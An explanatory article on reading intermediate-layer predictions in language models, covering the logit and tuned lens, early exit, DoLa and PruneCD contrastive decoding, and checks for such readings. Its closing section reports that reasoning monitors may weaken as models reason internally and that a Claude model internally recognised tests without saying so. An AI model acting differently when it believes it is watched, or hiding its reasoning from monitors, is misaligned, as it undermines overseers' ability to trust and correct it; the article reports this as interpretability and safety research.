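Some methods use a middle layer's prediction as the model's answer and skip the remaining layers (early exit). Others subtract it from the final prediction (layer contrast). Both uses depend on what the upper layers do. If those layers only sharpened the middle layer's prediction, stopping early would never change the most probable token.

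### False examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a case where stopping early improves the answers. They gave language models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, followed by a new item to label. The examples in a prompt were either all labelled correctly or all mislabelled in a consistent way, so that every positive sentence might carry the label "negative". They used the logit lens to decode the label at every layer of 11 models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on 14 datasets.

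In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false examples. The two accuracies then diverged at a "critical layer" that hardly varied between tasks. In the 28-layer GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Above that point, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with false ones. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy when the researchers zeroed parts of the model after layer 16.

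| Parts removed after layer 16 | False examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Everything | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

False examples lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points, and stopping at layer 16 recovered about 10 of them. Removing only the late attention heads did almost as well. Stopping at a fixed layer helped less in the two other models with published averages. GPT-2 XL gained 2.7 points, and GPT-NeoX-20B gained 0.9, which is within the margin of error.

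To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues used a toy dataset to pick five heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new item. Removing these heads narrowed the gap between correct and false prompts by 38.9% on average across the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads barely narrowed it. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's. So in this case the upper layers re-rank the labels by copying false ones from the prompt.

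The researchers call this "overthinking", but the final answer isn't clearly a mistake. After 40 examples with swapped labels, a swapped label is the best guess at how the text continues. The middle layers do better at a different task, identifying what the sentence means. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", which have no meaning of their own, stopping early no longer beat chance.

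These models are now several years old. Belrose and colleagues soon used the tuned lens to find the same pattern in other models, including a small BLOOM. They also extended the idea to detecting prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a model's input to override its instructions. The last layers of the more recent Phi-4-Reasoning also replaced correct answers to the family stories, though apparently for a different reason.

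### How DoLa contrasts two layers

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, did the opposite and favoured whatever the upper layers add. They had noticed that LLaMA 7B's intermediate predictions for function words, and for words copied from the question, hardly changed after the middle layers. Predictions for names and dates were still changing in the last few layers. If facts emerge late, subtracting an earlier prediction should bring them out:

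score(w) = ln q_final(w) − ln q_early(w)

Here q_final and q_early are the probabilities that the final layer and an earlier layer give to token w, both decoded with the model's own unembedding. A softmax turns the scores into a new distribution. For each token it generates, DoLa picks the earlier layer from a set range, choosing the one whose prediction differs most from the final layer's.

Suppose the question is what the capital of Washington state is. The right answer is Olympia, but Seattle is better known. With made-up probabilities, DoLa would work like this:

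| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Final ÷ early | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.90 |

The softmax undoes the logarithm, so DoLa's probabilities are the ratios of final to earlier probability, rescaled to add up to 1. Ratios alone could favor a nonsense token, because one that rose from one in a billion to one in ten thousand would have a ratio of 100,000. DoLa therefore excludes any token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.

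If the upper layers add no facts and only sharpen the prediction by doubling every logit, subtracting the early logits gives the early logits back, so DoLa keeps the tokens in the same order. If they instead flatten the prediction by halving every logit, the subtraction reverses the order. For example, if the probabilities of three tokens go from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, the ratios of final to early probability are about 0.8, 1.3 and 2.1, so DoLa would choose the least likely token. This is a risk when the early layer is close to the top, since the last layers of many models flatten the prediction somewhat.

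In the original tests on four LLaMA models, DoLa raised scores by 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the largest model, the share of written answers that were both true and informative rose from 34.8% to 49.2%. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, the changes ranged from −0.3 to +2.8 points.

### DoLa on other models

Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families and also found a flaw in the original scoring. The 2023 paper scored a multiple-choice answer by adding up DoLa's raw scores for the answer's tokens without applying the softmax. Unlike log probabilities, raw scores can be positive, so an answer could score higher just by being longer.

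The table gives corrected TruthfulQA results for six of the models. "Accuracy" is how often the model ranked the one true answer highest, and "true share" is the share of probability it gave to true answers when a question had several.

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, DoLa | True share, normal | True share, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26% | 32% | 41% | 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 37% | 52% |
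| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 49% | 49% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% | 34% | 54% | 54% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 58% | 51% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% | 39% | 63% | 46% |

With the original scoring, LLaMA 7B's true share was 64%. Only LLaMA 7B and Pythia clearly improved, even though the researchers reported the settings that gave each model its best accuracy. On a second test, in which models pick the factual continuation of a news text, LLaMA 7B gained 5 points, Pythia lost 3, and the other eight models changed by no more than 1.

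Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues blame DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across the layers. Using the logit lens, they found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low until a certain layer, then rose together. In the Washington example, both cities might then have the same probability in the early layer, say 0.00001. DoLa would divide both final probabilities by the same number, and "Seattle" would still win. They couldn't explain why models differ. They suspected a second stage of pretraining that many recent models go through, but OLMo, the one model they could check, already showed the late rise long before that stage.

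*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the early predictions DoLa uses contain little information. On 1,000 trivia questions, the layers DoLa chose in Llama 3.1 8B had an average entropy of 11.75 nats, compared with 1.37 for the final layer. The maximum for this model's vocabulary is about 11.76, so the early predictions were almost uniform. On average, fewer than one of their top 25 tokens was also in the final layer's top 25. DoLa's selection rule makes this worse because it picks the layer that differs most from the final one, which is often the layer the lens decodes worst. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using attention to choose the layer instead.

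Yu and colleagues attribute the flat predictions to an early layer missing the "final sharpening stage", but that can't be the whole explanation, because sharpening alone wouldn't change the top 25 candidates. The layers in between must either re-rank the candidates heavily or convert them into a form the unembedding can use.

Their method, PruneCD, avoids the problem by removing a few of the model's inner layers and running the rest to the end. The weakened model's predictions had an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's. Subtracting these predictions from the full model's raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.2% to 81.4%, while DoLa reached 78.2%. On the trivia questions, the gain was only half a point.

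### Stopping early to save time

Early exit uses the middle layer's prediction to make a model faster. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, tested the standard form of it:

1. Run the model up to a chosen exit layer.
2. Decode a prediction there with a trained readout, much like a tuned lens.
3. If the top token's probability is above a threshold, write that token and skip the remaining layers.
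4. Otherwise, run the remaining layers and use the final prediction.

Skipping layers saves less computation than those layers would have used, because the confidence check needs its own pass through the unembedding. In the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B, that pass takes the same computation as five layers. In the 7B version, whose layers are larger, it takes the same as 2.4 layers. Skipped layers also produce no keys and values for later tokens to attend to, so the system has to estimate them from the exit layer's state.

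How many layers a model can skip depends heavily on the readout. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) used the plain unembedding and let models exit only where the logits already resembled the final ones, a comparison a real system couldn't make before exiting. They then measured the largest share of layers each model could skip while losing at most about five points of accuracy. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.7%, Llama 3 8B 0.18%, Qwen3 8B 0.10%, and gpt-oss-20b the most, at 7.3%. They conclude that newer models have fewer redundant layers.

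Part of that decline may come from the readout. Kaplan found that at the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the plain unembedding gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time, while a trained matrix did so 61–78% of the time. A token was acceptable if it was among the full model's most probable tokens, counted from the top until their probabilities added up to 90%. A small neural network did little better than the matrix, so the remaining errors probably reflect what the model hasn't yet computed by that layer.

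With the trained readout, the share of tokens the model could write early varied widely by type of text. Kaplan placed the exit halfway up Qwen 2.5 1.5B and set a threshold for each type so that 90% of the early tokens were acceptable. The model could then write 96% of its tokens early for arithmetic word problems, 67% when extracting facts from news passages, 22% for explanations in English, and 8% for explanations of the same topics in Chinese. The low figure for Chinese fits the finding that models often settle on the words of the output language late. With a single threshold for all types of text, the 7B model ran an estimated 1.13 to 1.38 times as fast as normal, and timings on a laptop came close to the estimates. Kaplan also cites River-LLM, a 2026 method with reported speedups of 1.71 to 2.16 times on mathematics and code.

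### The few tokens that carry the answer

Models exited early most often on arithmetic, but early exit also harmed their performance most there. Kaplan tested three models on 60 new word problems, with the exit set halfway through the layers.

| Model | Full model | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60 correct | 11 correct | 10 correct |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60 correct | 34 correct | 12 correct |
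| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 correct | 40 correct | 28 correct |

At the lower threshold, 87.4% of Qwen 2.5 7B's early tokens on arithmetic were acceptable, more than on any other type of text, yet the model got only 12 problems right. A typical solution has about 200 tokens, and perhaps five of them give the answer. Most of the rest belong to stock phrases that a middle layer can predict. When asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the early-exit system wrote a plausible sentence about division, then gave the distance as 1,000 miles.

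Token-by-token agreement, which Gupta and colleagues also used in their early-exit check, can't detect this because it gives every token equal weight. Kaplan points out that it would also miss a wrong date or name in ordinary prose. Mistakes also accumulate as the model writes. When Qwen 2.5 0.5B took every token from its middle layer, the text typically stayed coherent for only about eight tokens.

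A safer use of middle layers is speculative decoding, which here means drafting several tokens from middle-layer predictions and checking them all in one pass of the full model. The full model rejects tokens it wouldn't have produced, so a bad intermediate prediction slows generation but doesn't change the output.

### Checking a middle-layer prediction

These failures suggest five checks for anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from an intermediate prediction.

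1. Choose a lens that fits the question. The tuned lens suits questions about how early the final token becomes recoverable, and the Jacobian lens suits questions about intermediate concepts. For early exit, the relevant readout is the one the system will use. mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, explains many other variants and links to a table for choosing among them. With the wrong lens, even an accurate readout answers the wrong question, as "orange" would for someone who wanted to know how Claude was going to finish "crookedly".

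2. Decode the same state with a second lens. If the answer appears much earlier in one than in the other, its apparent depth depends partly on the readout. The later lens may be failing to read the layer's coordinates, or the earlier one may be forecasting. Fitting can also introduce errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text used to fit the Jacobian lens add so much noise that they corrupt its average. Their J++ lens mostly discards these positions, so a word that appears only in the older version deserves suspicion.

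3. Compare the result with a baseline for frequent tokens. This means decoding the same layer on many unrelated prompts. A token that ranks just as high there is probably a default, and provides no evidence about the prompt in question. Halawi and colleagues built a similar correction into their accuracy scores. On tasks with two labels, they counted an answer as right if the correct label's probability was above its own median for the dataset. If a layer gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for one sentence but 0.8 for a typical one, that counts as evidence for "negative". The corrected score measures what information the layer contains, which may differ from the answer it would give.

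4. Find where rank and probability settle, separately. One depth is the layer after which the top token stops changing. The other is the layer after which its probability stays close to the final value, say within 0.05. If the rank settles first, the layers in between sharpen or flatten. If the rank is still changing when the probabilities have nearly settled, the leading tokens are close and small additions decide between them. If neither settles until the end, the upper layers are still forming the answer or converting it. Wei and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's logits resembled the final ones from early on while its top ten tokens kept changing. In Qwen2 7B, the top ten began to match while the logits still looked very different. Their similarity measure changes if every logit rises by the same amount, which has no effect on probabilities, so it may exaggerate this difference. It is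 best to measure both depths at the tokens that carry the answer.

5. Intervene on the model. Copying the state at that layer from a prompt with a different answer should change the output to match. If nothing changes, the lens may have found information that the model doesn't use at that position. If the output changes at a layer where the lens shows nothing, the lens is detecting the answer too late, as seems to happen with multiple-choice letters. Ablation needs a comparison with random components, like the random heads in GPT-J. Self-repair can also hide the effect of removing a component.

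### Reading reasoning that models don't write out

AI companies now have a practical reason to get such readings right. They monitor their models partly by reading the reasoning the models write before answering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic, explains that this monitoring may become less reliable as models do more of their reasoning internally. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

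The team has therefore shifted from a long-term effort to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One aim is to detect misaligned behaviour that a model's text doesn't reveal. Another is to investigate, after an incident such as an attack on real computer systems, why the model misbehaved. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

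A list of single tokens may be too crude for this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an internal state in ordinary sentences and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its text.

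That matters because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. But the training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the state, not for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts.
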